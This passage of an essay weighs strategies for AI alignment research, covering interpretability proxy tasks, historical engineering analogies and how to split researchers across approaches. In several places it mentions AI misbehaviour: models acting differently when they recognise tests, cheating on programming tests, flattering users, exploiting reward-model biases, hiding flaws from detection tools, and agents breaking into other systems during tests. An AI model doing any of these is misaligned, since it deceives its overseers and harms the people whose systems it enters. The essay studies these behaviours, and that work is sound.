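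The team's proposal therefore differs from the lasting, shared score that Marks wants, because a proxy task may belong to a single project and researchers should drop it if it stops tracking the North Star. The team warns against optimising proxy tasks blindly as benchmarks, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly announce their lies. This approach is less vulnerable to Goodhart's law than a permanent score, but it does less to address Marks's complaint that different groups' results are hard to compare.

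Researchers also disagreed about where to look for proxy tasks. The team prefers studying real misbehaviour in current models, because oddities found in toy models and model organisms may not carry over to anything else. A commenter replied that current models are poor guides too. Researchers can now get a model to reveal secrets by writing the start of its answer, but the commenter expected smarter models to detect this trick, and thought a model organism built to recognise it would teach researchers more. The team accepted using model organisms to test a specific prediction like this one, but doubted that open-ended exploration of them would discover much.

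### Exploring first and testing later

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic works more freely. It picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries every available tool until it understands what is going on, according to a description Google DeepMind wrote with his help. Lindsey uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. He finds them less helpful during the research and is wary of focusing on them too much.

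One project he supervised began with the question of what "the Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent the character. Only then could they ask something measurable, such as whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. In DeepMind's account, the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started by looking for a proxy task.

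A target can also spoil a measurement. The work on suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested began when someone wondered what would happen. If the researchers had then adjusted the steering to maximize blackmail, the amount of blackmail would have been poor evidence of how the model normally behaves.

A made-up example shows what a strict time limit gains and loses. Suppose one exploratory project in ten leads to a discovery. Half of the discoveries show promise within two weeks, and the other half only after eight. In 48 weeks, a researcher who drops every unpromising project after two weeks can try 24 projects and expect 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 discoveries, ignoring the time needed to follow them up. A researcher who gives each project eight weeks can try only six and expect 0.3 quick discoveries and 0.3 slow ones. If a slow discovery is worth v times as much as a quick one, the two plans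 are equally good when

1.2 = 0.3 + 0.3v

which gives v = 3. The time limit is better unless slow discoveries are worth more than three times as much. Members of Nanda's team themselves disagree about how much undirected science to support, and nobody has measured this ratio for interpretability.

DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can explore more freely because it has excellent judgement and sees new models and private training data before almost anyone else, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. Most researchers don't have that access. DeepMind therefore tells people whose explorations keep failing to do more focused work and build their skills. Ngo thinks newcomers should learn judgement by following their own ideas. Neither side offers evidence about which kind of training works better.

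### Ngo's objection

Ngo objected to the reasons the Google DeepMind team gave for choosing projects. The team asks how a project would help AI go well, whether interpretability researchers are the right people to do it, and whether it could bring benefits within about ten years. Ngo expects such questions to steer people away from important scientific work. He argues that neither Darwin nor Newton could easily have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team answers that long-term progress can usually be divided into shorter steps, so feedback is valuable even if highly capable AI is 20 years away.

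*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) defended open-ended research with the story of Venetian glass. By 1600, craftsmen on the island of Murano were making fine glass into spectacles, a practical trade. In 1609 Galileo ground lenses from the same glass and raised the telescope's magnification from three times to twenty. He impressed the Venetian Senate by showing it ships far out at sea. Then he turned the telescope to the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest to see, and found the moons of Jupiter.

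A reader objected that this made Galileo sound idly curious, when he had long been struggling with the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The revised story supports exploration guided by an important question, which is close to what Lindsey's team does. It also provides some support for measurable engineering, because Galileo might not have seen the moons with the weaker telescope.

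Ngo then criticised much of AI safety research for having lost its ambition. His examples included evaluations, forecasts, demonstrations of alarming behaviour and safety cases, which he thought mostly served to persuade politicians and could not solve misalignment even if they succeeded. He considered DeepMind's new direction more principled, but still a step towards less ambitious research. After Rohin Shah of DeepMind challenged him, Ngo regretted calling all this work "marginalist", because the term conflated political work with engineering meant to make models more aligned. He wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that would let people know in advance whether a solution works.

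Shah answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. He thinks methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, even if nobody can be sure of this beforehand. He also appealed to a logistic curve, on which the chance of a good outcome is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where x stands for how well prepared people are. A small improvement in x raises p by about p(1 − p) times as much. If the chance of success is 50 per cent, an improvement of 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the same improvement adds about 0.1 points. Shah was therefore surprised that Ngo, who puts the risk of catastrophe below half, expects so little from incremental work.

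The curve assumes that the work increases x, and Ngo doubts this. He thinks engineering may reduce the risk, but only with luck, and can also do harm. Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of intelligent agents) and mechanistic interpretability are about the only areas of AI safety that seem reliably good to him. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven most of the AI progress that created the danger. If uncertain side effects count against engineering, they also count against open-ended science. No proxy task could settle this dispute, because it is about how whole research programmes affect the world.

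### Full understanding, with metrics

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, gives two reasons to keep trying to understand neural networks completely. First, a model's behaviour may not reveal which of several explanations is true, for instance whether it is scheming. Gao compares this to debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess from those, or use a debugger to watch the program run, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Second, future AI will probably differ greatly from today's, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

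Ngo could accept both reasons, but Gao also says that a field needs good feedback and that ambitious interpretability already has it. One measure he likes tests explanations of single features. Researchers write down when a feature should be active, replace its real activity with what the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs as well. Another tests circuits, the small sets of components that supposedly produce a behaviour. Researchers replace the activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from other inputs, which should not hurt the model's performance if the explanation is right.

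The strictest forms of these tests give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so they can't show which of two methods is better. Researchers therefore have to start with weaker tests and move to stricter ones as their methods improve, somewhat as DARPA moved from artificial vocabularies to telephone calls. Gao thinks researchers have little incentive to do this extra work, because a result that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

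Researchers have made progress on the weaker tests. In 2022 an explanation of one simple language skill in a small model involved more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation covered more than 1,500 channels, and it left out another major part of the network. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they do this by training new models designed to have simple circuits, which is easier than explaining a model somebody else has built. Gao expects the method can be extended to existing models.

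DeepMind and Gao therefore disagree about what a metric should measure. Gao's tests measure how much of a network an explanation accounts for. DeepMind says that even the most ambitious work should be judged by what people can do with it, because its experience with reconstruction error showed that a partial explanation's score may mean little. Gao's tests are much stricter than reconstruction error, but an explanation that accounts for 60 per cent of a behaviour may still leave out the part that matters for safety.

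A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding was attainable, because a model contains too much detail for a person to hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model undermined the answer. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying. Another commenter gave a better reason to try, arguing that training models to look good on a tool that gives only partial understanding encourages them to hide whatever the tool detects. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade. That commenter had in mind research that could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, whereas DeepMind especially values work that does so within two to five.

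### Training an interpreter

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Nanda and Gao, proposes training an AI assistant to understand models. Researchers would choose a measurable task that requires knowledge of a model's internal structure, such as predicting the model's behavior from its activations, and train the assistant on huge numbers of examples. The assistant would then have to explain to people what it had learned.

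In an early version, called a Predictive Concept Decoder, one part of the assistant compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts. Another part sees only this list and uses it to predict the model's behaviour or answer a user's questions, so its answers must depend on something a person can inspect. More data and computing power should also improve the assistant, which is less clearly true of explanations that people work out by hand.

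This combines the two positions, but much depends on what the list includes. The assistant can score highly for correct predictions even if people misunderstand the concepts it uses. The post suggests rewarding assistants for how well a person performs with their help, possibly with another language model standing in for the person. That would bring the score closer to human understanding, but it would also create a new proxy for the assistant to exploit.

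Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, thinks calls for "concrete tasks" are still too vague. A task should specify the possible states of the world, the actions a person can choose, the information the person sees, and a rule that scores each action in each state. Researchers also need to know how the information and the states are related in their test data. They can then work out the most that any tool could contribute:

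value of information = best possible average score with the information − best possible average score without it

Suppose an auditor has to flag models that were trained on toxic comments, and 30 per cent of the models were. With no other information, the auditor does best by never flagging anything, and is right 70 per cent of the time. If a perfect reasoner with all the available information would be right 74 per cent of the time, even an excellent tool can add only 4 points, and good and bad tools will look alike on the test. If the perfect reasoner would be right 95 per cent of the time, a tool can add up to 25 points, and the test is much more useful.

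Hullman adds that explanations usually can't raise this ceiling, because they are calculated from information that a perfect reasoner would already have used. They can only help real people get closer to it. This limit applies when the auditor already has everything the explanation is based on. But an auditor who sees only a model's answers can learn something new from a tool that reads the model's internal activity.

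The experiment on harmful requests does well by this standard. The linear probe's near-perfect results showed that the activations contained the necessary information, so the task did not cause the autoencoders' poor performance. Studies with human participants are often harder to interpret. Hullman finds that researchers sometimes give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another, so a participant who seems to have misused a tool may have been pursuing a different goal.

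### A discovery from open exploration

The results of 2026 so far give each side some support. In AuditBench, a shared test of the kind Marks wanted, interpretability tools mostly did worse than elaborate questioning. Then in July, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), reporting a discovery that began with a question from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once, and this is the information people can report and reason with. The researchers asked whether language models have something similar.

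They looked for internal activity that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer of the network, they calculated how a small change in the activation h would affect the network's final state, and averaged this over many positions in 1,000 texts. The result is a table of numbers, J. Multiplying by W, the model's own table for turning its final state into words, gives

word scores = W × J × h

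This description leaves out a rescaling step. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later. Averaging separates this general disposition from what the model happens to be saying in one text.

The words often name ideas that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, and they seem to play a part in the model's reasoning. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe an experiment in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model that was reading a Spanish text. When asked which language it was reading, the model answered French, and it gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it could still continue the text in fluent Spanish.

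Gurnee and colleagues also used the method in safety audits. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, it turned up the words "reward" and "bias". As in AuditBench, such clues may be hard to interpret without knowing the flaw, so a blind audit would better test the method's practical value.

Their stronger evidence comes from a new training method. If a model reasons with things it might say later, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. When they removed the new ethical concepts from its internal activity, most of the improvement disappeared. This is the kind of measurable result DeepMind asks for, and it came at the end of the research, where Lindsey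 would put it.

Outside researchers have also examined the work. Dehaene and colleagues report that Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, called the discovery a landmark but noted that an early draft did not show the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry of information that they see in brains. Anthropic's researchers then added experiments that partly addressed this. They acknowledge that their method is approximate, mostly finds concepts that fit in a single token, and produces little but noise in roughly the first third of the network.

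This is good evidence that free exploration can lead to useful and testable discoveries, at least for a team with Anthropic's access to models. It is much weaker evidence of how often that happens, because people publish the explorations that worked and rarely mention the months they spent on the others. It also has little bearing on Gao's bet. The activity the method identifies makes up less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer, so most of the network remains unexplained. Gao's next target is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, and nobody expected him to reach it within a year.

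## How far can engineering get ahead of scientific understanding?

If nobody can yet fully explain a language model from 2018, developers will spend some years trying to make AI systems safe without understanding them. In his reply to Marks, Ngo doubted that engineers would get far without "a firm scientific foundation". The LessWrong commenter who thought alignment claims were hard to check sees science as only a means to building AI systems with the right properties. Engineers have sometimes gone well beyond the science of their day, so the commenter thinks alignment engineers might too.

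The 2017 argument over whether machine learning is alchemy was about the same question. Ali Rahimi conceded that alchemy had often worked. Alchemists developed medicines, dyes and better glass, though they also expected to turn base metals into gold. Rahimi was happy for people to build photo-sharing services this way, but not systems that affect health care or public debate. Yann LeCun replied, in part, that inventions had nearly always come before the theory explaining them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, aeroplanes before they understood aerodynamics, and steam engines before thermodynamics.

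The steam engine is a good test of the two claims because engineers in one English county improved it for decades by comparing published performance figures.

### Duty in Cornwall

The tin and copper mines of Cornwall flooded easily, and the coal for their pumping engines came by sea from Wales, which made it expensive. Mine owners therefore cared a great deal about an engine's duty, a measure of fuel efficiency devised by James Watt:

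duty = (pounds of water raised × height in feet)/bushels of coal burned

In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly publication, Lean's Engine Reporter, to compare the engines working in the county. Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer, recorded how much coal each engine used and read its number of strokes from a counter in a locked box. He used the stroke count and the size of the pumps to calculate how much water the engine had raised. The Reporter also described each engine's design and operation, so rivals could copy whatever seemed to work.

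The figures below come from *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001), by the economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari. The last column assumes that a bushel of coal weighed 84 pounds and contained roughly 900 million foot-pounds of energy.

| Engine | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's energy used |
|---|---|---|
| John Smeaton's best, 1772 | 9.45 | 1% |
| Watt's early pumping engine | 18 | 2% |
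| Watt's mature design | 26 | 3% |
| Cornish average, 1821 | 28 | 3% |
| Cornish best, 1821 | 47 | 5% |
| Cornish average, about 1844 | over 50 | 6% |
| Cornish best, about 1844 | over 100 | 11% |

The best Cornish engines therefore did about four times as much work per bushel as Watt's. Their builders used steam at higher pressure and closed the inlet valve early in each stroke, so the steam already in the cylinder kept pushing the piston as it expanded. They also enlarged the boilers, reduced friction in the pumps and took great care not to waste heat. William Pole, who wrote a treatise on these engines in 1844, found the changes so small and gradual that he could hardly say who had made them or when. Marks hopes for this kind of progress when he describes a score that registers small gains over many years.

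Mine investors and engineers in Cornwall had unusual reasons to share what they learned. Investors usually owned parts of several mines, so they gained when engines improved anywhere in the county. The mines hired engineers one job at a time, so a high published duty was good advertising. Cornish engineers largely stopped taking out patents. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, calculates that their share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4 per cent before 1813 to 0.9 per cent afterwards, while they were developing the best engines in the country. Some continued to build a rival two-cylinder type, so sharing a measure did not lead everyone to a single design.

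It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from publishing the engines' duty. Watt's patent expired in 1800, and the mines neglected their engines for the next eleven years, so freedom to copy was evidently not enough to improve them. But Richard Trevithick built the first high-pressure engine of the Cornish type at about the time the reports began, and engineers might have spread his idea without the reports.

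Engineers could also inflate the number. Lean worked from the size of the pumps, so an engine could get credit for water that had leaked. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) discusses another historian who seems to think that engineers systematically exaggerated their figures. Even that historian accepts that the reports raised the engines' average performance, and engineers who came to inspect the engines at the time were impressed.

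### The explanation came later

The theory of the time could not explain these results. In 1838 an engineer named G. H. Palmer used the caloric theory, which treated heat as an indestructible fluid, to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. He concluded that the Cornish reports, which described performance "surpassing the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform", must be wrong. Within a few years the average Cornish engine had passed his limit. Engineers would have made better decisions by relying on the published duty figures than on the caloric theory.

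The French engineer Sadi Carnot had published the essential idea in 1824, but few people read it. Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and William Thomson in 1851 combined it with the conservation of energy to produce modern thermodynamics, roughly forty years after the first report. According to this theory, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

where T(hot) is the temperature of the steam and T(cold) that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. High-pressure steam is hotter, so it raises the limit. With a condenser at 40 °C (313 K), steam at 110 °C (383 K) has a limit of about 18 per cent, and steam at 140 °C (413 K) about 24 per cent. Cornish engineers had found the right direction without knowing that temperature was what mattered.

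The lack of an explanation did hold steam engineering back. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, note that the Cornish engine was slow to spread to the rest of Britain, even though people widely discussed its fuel savings from the beginning. Northern manufacturers preferred Watt's low-pressure design until at least the late 1840s, and some dismissed the reported figures as gross exaggerations. Cheaper coal gave them less reason to switch, but they also had no theory they could use to judge whether the results from Cornish mines were believable. Progress in Cornwall itself slowed after about 1846. Half a century later, Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's limit and designed a new kind of engine to get closer to it. His engine of 1897 turned about 26 per cent of its fuel's energy into work, more than twice the share of the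 best Cornish engines.

If a fourfold improvement counts as getting far, this evidence contradicts Ngo's claim that engineers won't get far without a scientific foundation. He could answer that engineers eventually got much further with thermodynamics, and that nobody would have arrived at Diesel's engine by adjusting the valves on Cornish engines.

Duty also measured an engine's performance, whereas alignment researchers are trying to make AI systems safe. An engine could achieve an excellent duty even if its high-pressure boiler was at risk of exploding. In 1855 steam users in Manchester founded an association to prevent explosions and save fuel, using Lean's reports as their model, but Nuvolari says that only a small portion of owners joined. Boilers became reasonably safe only around 1900, after decades of work on valves, materials and inspection, and long after engineers had learned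 to save coal.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

Clark Eldridge, an engineer for Washington State, designed a conservative suspension bridge for the Tacoma Narrows, with trusses 25 feet deep to stiffen the deck. The state couldn't afford it. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* explains that the federal agency paying for the bridge insisted on bringing in a specialist, Leon Moisseiff, to find a cheaper design. Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid girders 8 feet deep.

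He justified this with deflection theory, which, as STRUCTURE magazine describes it, accounts for the way a suspended deck's own weight helps hold it steady under traffic. By that theory, the trusses appeared to add little stiffness to a main span of 2,800 feet. The finished deck was 1/350 as deep as the span was long and 1/72 as wide, which made it narrower for its length than any earlier bridge. Its designers expected it to withstand winds of 120 miles an hour. On 7 November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, it broke apart in a wind of 42 miles an hour.

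Moisseiff had allowed for wind as a steady sideways push, but moving air can also feed energy into a deck that is already moving. Suppose that in each swing the wind adds a share w of the deck's energy of motion and friction removes a share d. After n swings the energy is

Eₙ = E₀ × (1 + w − d)ⁿ

If w is 5 percentage points smaller than d, less than 5 per cent of the energy is left after 60 swings, but if w is 5 points larger, the energy grows about nineteenfold. The 5-point differences are invented, but the bridge was twisting 12 times a minute near the end, so 60 swings would have taken five minutes. A small change in the wind or the deck can therefore turn a harmless movement into one that destroys the bridge, and a calculation for a steady push would not show this.

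The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge began to heave up and down while workers were still building it, and drivers nicknamed it Galloping Gertie. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, nobody believed the galloping made the bridge unsafe. Investigators found no structural damage from the vertical movement. On the morning the bridge collapsed, a cable band slipped and the deck started to twist, which nobody had seen it do before.

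Designers in 1940 knew very little about aerodynamics, so Ngo could use this as an example of engineering without a scientific foundation. But their predecessors had known even less and had built safer bridges. The Washington State Department of Transportation's history *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* recounts how wind wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. John Roebling responded by making the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 heavy and stiff. By the 1930s designers had forgotten why he did this and blamed the old failures on traffic and poor workmanship. Roebling's margin of safety had protected people from a force he couldn't calculate, and later engineers removed it because they trusted a good but incomplete theory.

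The federal investigators reached a similar view in 1941, writing that engineers already knew enough to build a safe suspension bridge of any practicable length and that further research would mainly make such bridges cheaper. The replacement for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1950 with trusses 33 feet deep. The American government now requires wind-tunnel tests on models of every bridge it helps to pay for. The Washington State Department of Transportation says that experts still disagree about exactly why the first bridge fell, so engineers have built safe bridges for decades without an agreed explanation of the collapse.

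That supports the LessWrong commenter's argument, but it depends on knowing what makes a bridge safer. An engineer who is unsure about the wind can add steel. AI developers can limit what a system may do or have people check its work, but they can't measure how much these precautions protect against a fault they haven't thought of.

### When can engineers safely go first?

Engineers who lack a theory learn by building something, seeing how it fails and changing the design. We can infer four conditions for doing this safely from the two cases. Failures must show up quickly, before people have repeated the mistake widely. They must be survivable, so that someone can try again. Tests must resemble actual use, or a design can pass them and later fail under conditions they didn't cover. Finally, the object must not react to being tested, or the results will describe only its behaviour during tests.

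| Condition | Cornish engines | Tacoma Narrows | Present AI systems | Much more capable AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures show quickly | Yes, for fuel use | Yes, but engineers misread them | Often | Doubtful if the system hides them |
| Failures are survivable | Yes for society, not always for workers | Yes | So far | Perhaps not |
| Tests resemble use | Yes, engineers measured working engines | No, calculations left out moving air | Partly | Hard to know in advance |
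| The object does not react to tests | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |

Many failures of current AI systems become obvious quickly. Users noticed within days that a version of GPT-4o flattered them, and OpenAI withdrew it. But a model that occasionally put a security hole in a program could go undetected for much longer. Seeing a problem also isn't enough if people misjudge it. The bridge's engineers watched the deck move for months and thought the motion was harmless. Developers who see a model cheat on programming tests could similarly misjudge what the cheating will lead to, even if they are right that it does little damage now.

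The less survivable a failure is, the more evidence a developer needs beforehand. Suppose a system fails catastrophically in a share p of its uses. The chance that it passes n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, a failure rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible. To show that the rate is below one in ten million, a developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure, all under realistic conditions. Engineers at a Cornish mine could install a new valve and check the next month's coal bill, but if one failure could be irreversible, developers need either an enormous number of tests or enough understanding to rule out failures they have never seen.

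Developers can make tests resemble real use by releasing a model in stages, so that its early customers in effect test it for everyone else. This works less well when the next model can do things the last one couldn't. Wind had wrecked shorter and lighter suspension bridges, but federal investigators found that engineers had not realised it could threaten one as large as Tacoma Narrows. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects a comparable change when AI systems become more powerful than people, because the range of things they could do, including deceiving people, will expand radically.

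Present AI systems already fail the condition that the object must not react to tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better partly because it recognised some of its tests as tests. Engines and bridges can't do this, but Cornish engineers could, and the locked box was meant to stop them from tampering with the count. Developers try to limit the problem in AI by suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, but nobody has shown that this removes all of the effect on its behaviour.

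The conditions therefore support a good deal of engineering on present systems, particularly on faults that are common and easy to see. They give much less support to continuing this way until AI systems are far more capable than people.

### Were existing methods enough in 2026?

Some researchers had become less worried about alignment by the start of 2026. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

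They had two reasons for their optimism. The first is that language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they pick up a fairly good understanding of human values before anyone trains them to behave well. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether an AI system could learn those values at all, because the most impressive systems at the time had learned by playing games against themselves. The second is that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. Garriga-Alonso argues that they will have this chance because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Training is expensive, each model improves slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth.

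His argument amounts to a claim that failures will remain visible and survivable. It gives less reason to think that tests will resemble actual use, or that models won't react to being tested. Smooth progress also wouldn't rule out an abrupt failure. For example, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed on a morning when the wind had risen by only a few miles an hour.

Researchers who still work on the problem were more cautious. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that safeguards can improve step by step along with models, but told Transformer that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because its models aren't superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt said basic methods for using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones had worked better than he expected, but he thought much of this would break down once models were far beyond human ability. Stuart Russell, a professor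 of computer science, believed safe AI was possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer and wouldn't do it without regulation.

Events later in the year count against the more confident view. In mid-2026, leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. Keeping an AI system within its instructions is close to the definition of alignment, and one of the world's best-funded developers had not managed it in time for the planned release.

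Garriga-Alonso could reasonably reply that this is how people learn from mistakes. People discovered the break-ins and survived them, and OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before it reached the public. The incidents are stronger evidence that existing methods are inadequate than that developers can't improve them by trial and error. But they are also a reason to worry about relying on trial and error, since some of the failures happened inside the tests that were supposed to make failure safe.

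### A disease that has not appeared yet

In 2021, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi asked how one would cure a disease that doesn't exist yet. Nobody could collect data on it or try out drugs. He thought alignment researchers faced the same problem because they were working on AI systems that nobody had built. Scientists normally propose a model and check it against the world, while engineers try a solution and fix what goes wrong. Shimi didn't want researchers to abandon either approach, but he argued that both lose their usual guarantees when there is nothing to test. Researchers can apply the results of an experiment on an existing system to a future one only by analogy, and they have to examine whether the analogy holds.

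He therefore also wanted researchers to borrow methods from other fields, and particularly liked theoretical computer science, where people prove things about programs nobody has written. One of its standard techniques is reduction. If solving a hard problem would also solve an easier one, then proving that the easier one has no solution proves that the hard one has none either. Shimi's everyday example is that somebody who can't run 5 kilometres can't run a marathon. He used the same reasoning to defend Goodhart's law against the objection that people's values change over time. If it is hard to aim an AI system at a fixed set of values using a proxy, it should be at least as hard when the values change, though he noted that people dispute whether changing values make the problem harder.

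By the same reasoning, experiments on today's models may be more useful for ruling out methods than for approving them. If auditors can't find a flaw in a model that hides it badly, they should not expect to find one in a model that hides it well. Success on the easier model is much weaker evidence about the harder one. There are exceptions. For example, asking a model to explain its own behaviour might fail now but work when models become better at explaining themselves.

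Shimi's comparison has become less exact since 2021. Researchers can now study AI systems that cheat, flatter users and recognize when they are being tested, which are somewhat like patients with early symptoms. They still don't know whether a much more capable system would have more severe versions of these problems or different ones.

### Steam engine, Apollo or P versus NP?

Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder best known for his interpretability research, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. It runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is an open problem in mathematics that asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Researchers can agree about every experiment so far and still place alignment at different points on this scale.

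One writer on the Alignment Forum tried to locate it by comparing years of work. The writer took the steam engine to mean the job of making steam engines safe, and asked AI models for rough estimates of the effort in each case:

| Problem | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
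| P versus NP, still unsolved | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

The writer then compared how far each project had got after about 10,000 person-years of work, which is near the middle of the range for alignment. Steam-engine safety reached that point in the 1880s, when it was close to finished. Rocketry reached it in about 1950, when engineers were still test-firing captured German missiles. The writer judged that alignment looks less complete than steam safety did then and more complete than rocketry did. That would make alignment harder than the steam engine and probably easier than Apollo, with 10 to 20 per cent of the work done.

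These figures are very uncertain. Different AI models gave estimates for alignment that barely overlapped, and the judgement that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done is a guess. The comparison also assumes that today's work will still help with alignment when AI systems become superhuman. If it won't, most of those person-years were spent on a different problem.

Effort is a poor measure of difficulty for problems as hard as P versus NP. Mathematicians have spent less time on it than engineers spent on boilers, and it is still open because they lack an idea, which more people and money might not produce. Marks's proposal to organise many people around a measurable target makes a lot of sense if alignment is like the steam engine or Apollo. If it is like P versus NP, Ngo is right that somebody has to find a new way of thinking first. The writer leans towards ordinary engineering, because safety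 in most fields comes from adding many layers of precautions, but can't rule out that one essential layer depends on a discovery nobody has made.

Olah's scale leaves out how people would learn they had failed. Rocket engineers watched many early rockets explode, and mathematicians can check a proposed proof of P versus NP line by line. A developer who wrongly believed that a highly capable AI system was aligned might have no comparable way to discover the mistake before relying on the system.

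## How should researchers be spread across competing approaches?

Researchers may not find out for years whether alignment can be solved by building and testing tools, like the steam engine, or needs a missing idea, like P versus NP. Until then, some can work on tools while others look for the idea, and the people who hire and fund them have to decide how many should do each.

### Two ways to find a molecule

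The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a day in 1787 when the evidence favours the old theory of burning, that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, by 51 to 49. At noon Antoine Lavoisier does an experiment that shifts the evidence to 51 to 49 in favour of his new chemistry. If every chemist works on the likelier theory, they all switch as soon as they hear the result. Each chemist has acted sensibly, but the community has put all its effort into a theory with a two-point lead. Someone in charge of all the chemists would have kept a good number working on each theory.

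Kitcher works out the mathematics for a simpler case, in which chemists can look for the structure of a molecule by either of two methods. The chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

P(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the most the method could ever achieve and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. The first few people raise the chance a lot and later ones add less and less.

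Suppose 100 alignment researchers can work on approach A or approach B. With n people, A succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) and B with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), and the success of one has no bearing on the success of the other. A is better for any given number of people. The chance that at least one approach works is

1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

which gives the following results:

| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one works |
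|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 49.7% |
| 90 | 10 | 53.6% |
| 80 | 20 | 55.7% |
| 60 | 40 | 56.8% |
| 50 | 50 | 56.1% |
| 0 | 100 | 19.9% |

The hundredth person on A adds less than 0.02 percentage points, while the first person on B adds about half a point. The best split is roughly 64 to 36, but any split with 50 to 80 people on A comes within about a point of it. Nobody knows the real numbers for alignment, but a funder who gets the proportions somewhat wrong loses little. Leaving B empty loses seven points.

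The advantage of splitting depends on the size of the field. If there are 28 researchers or fewer, all of them should work on A, because adding people to A still helps a lot. The advantage also depends on how different the approaches are. Kitcher's own calculation assumes that the two methods can't both work. On that assumption, a 60/40 split would succeed 65 per cent of the time instead of 57. If B could work only where A also would, people on B would add much less. A second team with a slightly different kind of sparse autoencoder is therefore a poor substitute for a team with a different idea of what might go wrong.

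Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. This is reasonable for the structure of a molecule but often doubtful for alignment. If researchers on B produce an attractive theory that nobody can test, adding people to B may just give researchers more ways to convince themselves of something false.

For rival theories, where the dispute has to be settled as well as the problem solved, Kitcher derives a different condition. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true, adding up to 1. Let p be the chance that the true theory overcomes its present difficulties if enough people work on it. Having everyone on the true theory is worth u₁, having everyone on the false one costs u₁, and trying both and settling the matter is worth a smaller amount, u₂. If there are enough people to give both theories a fair trial, they should divide when

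p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

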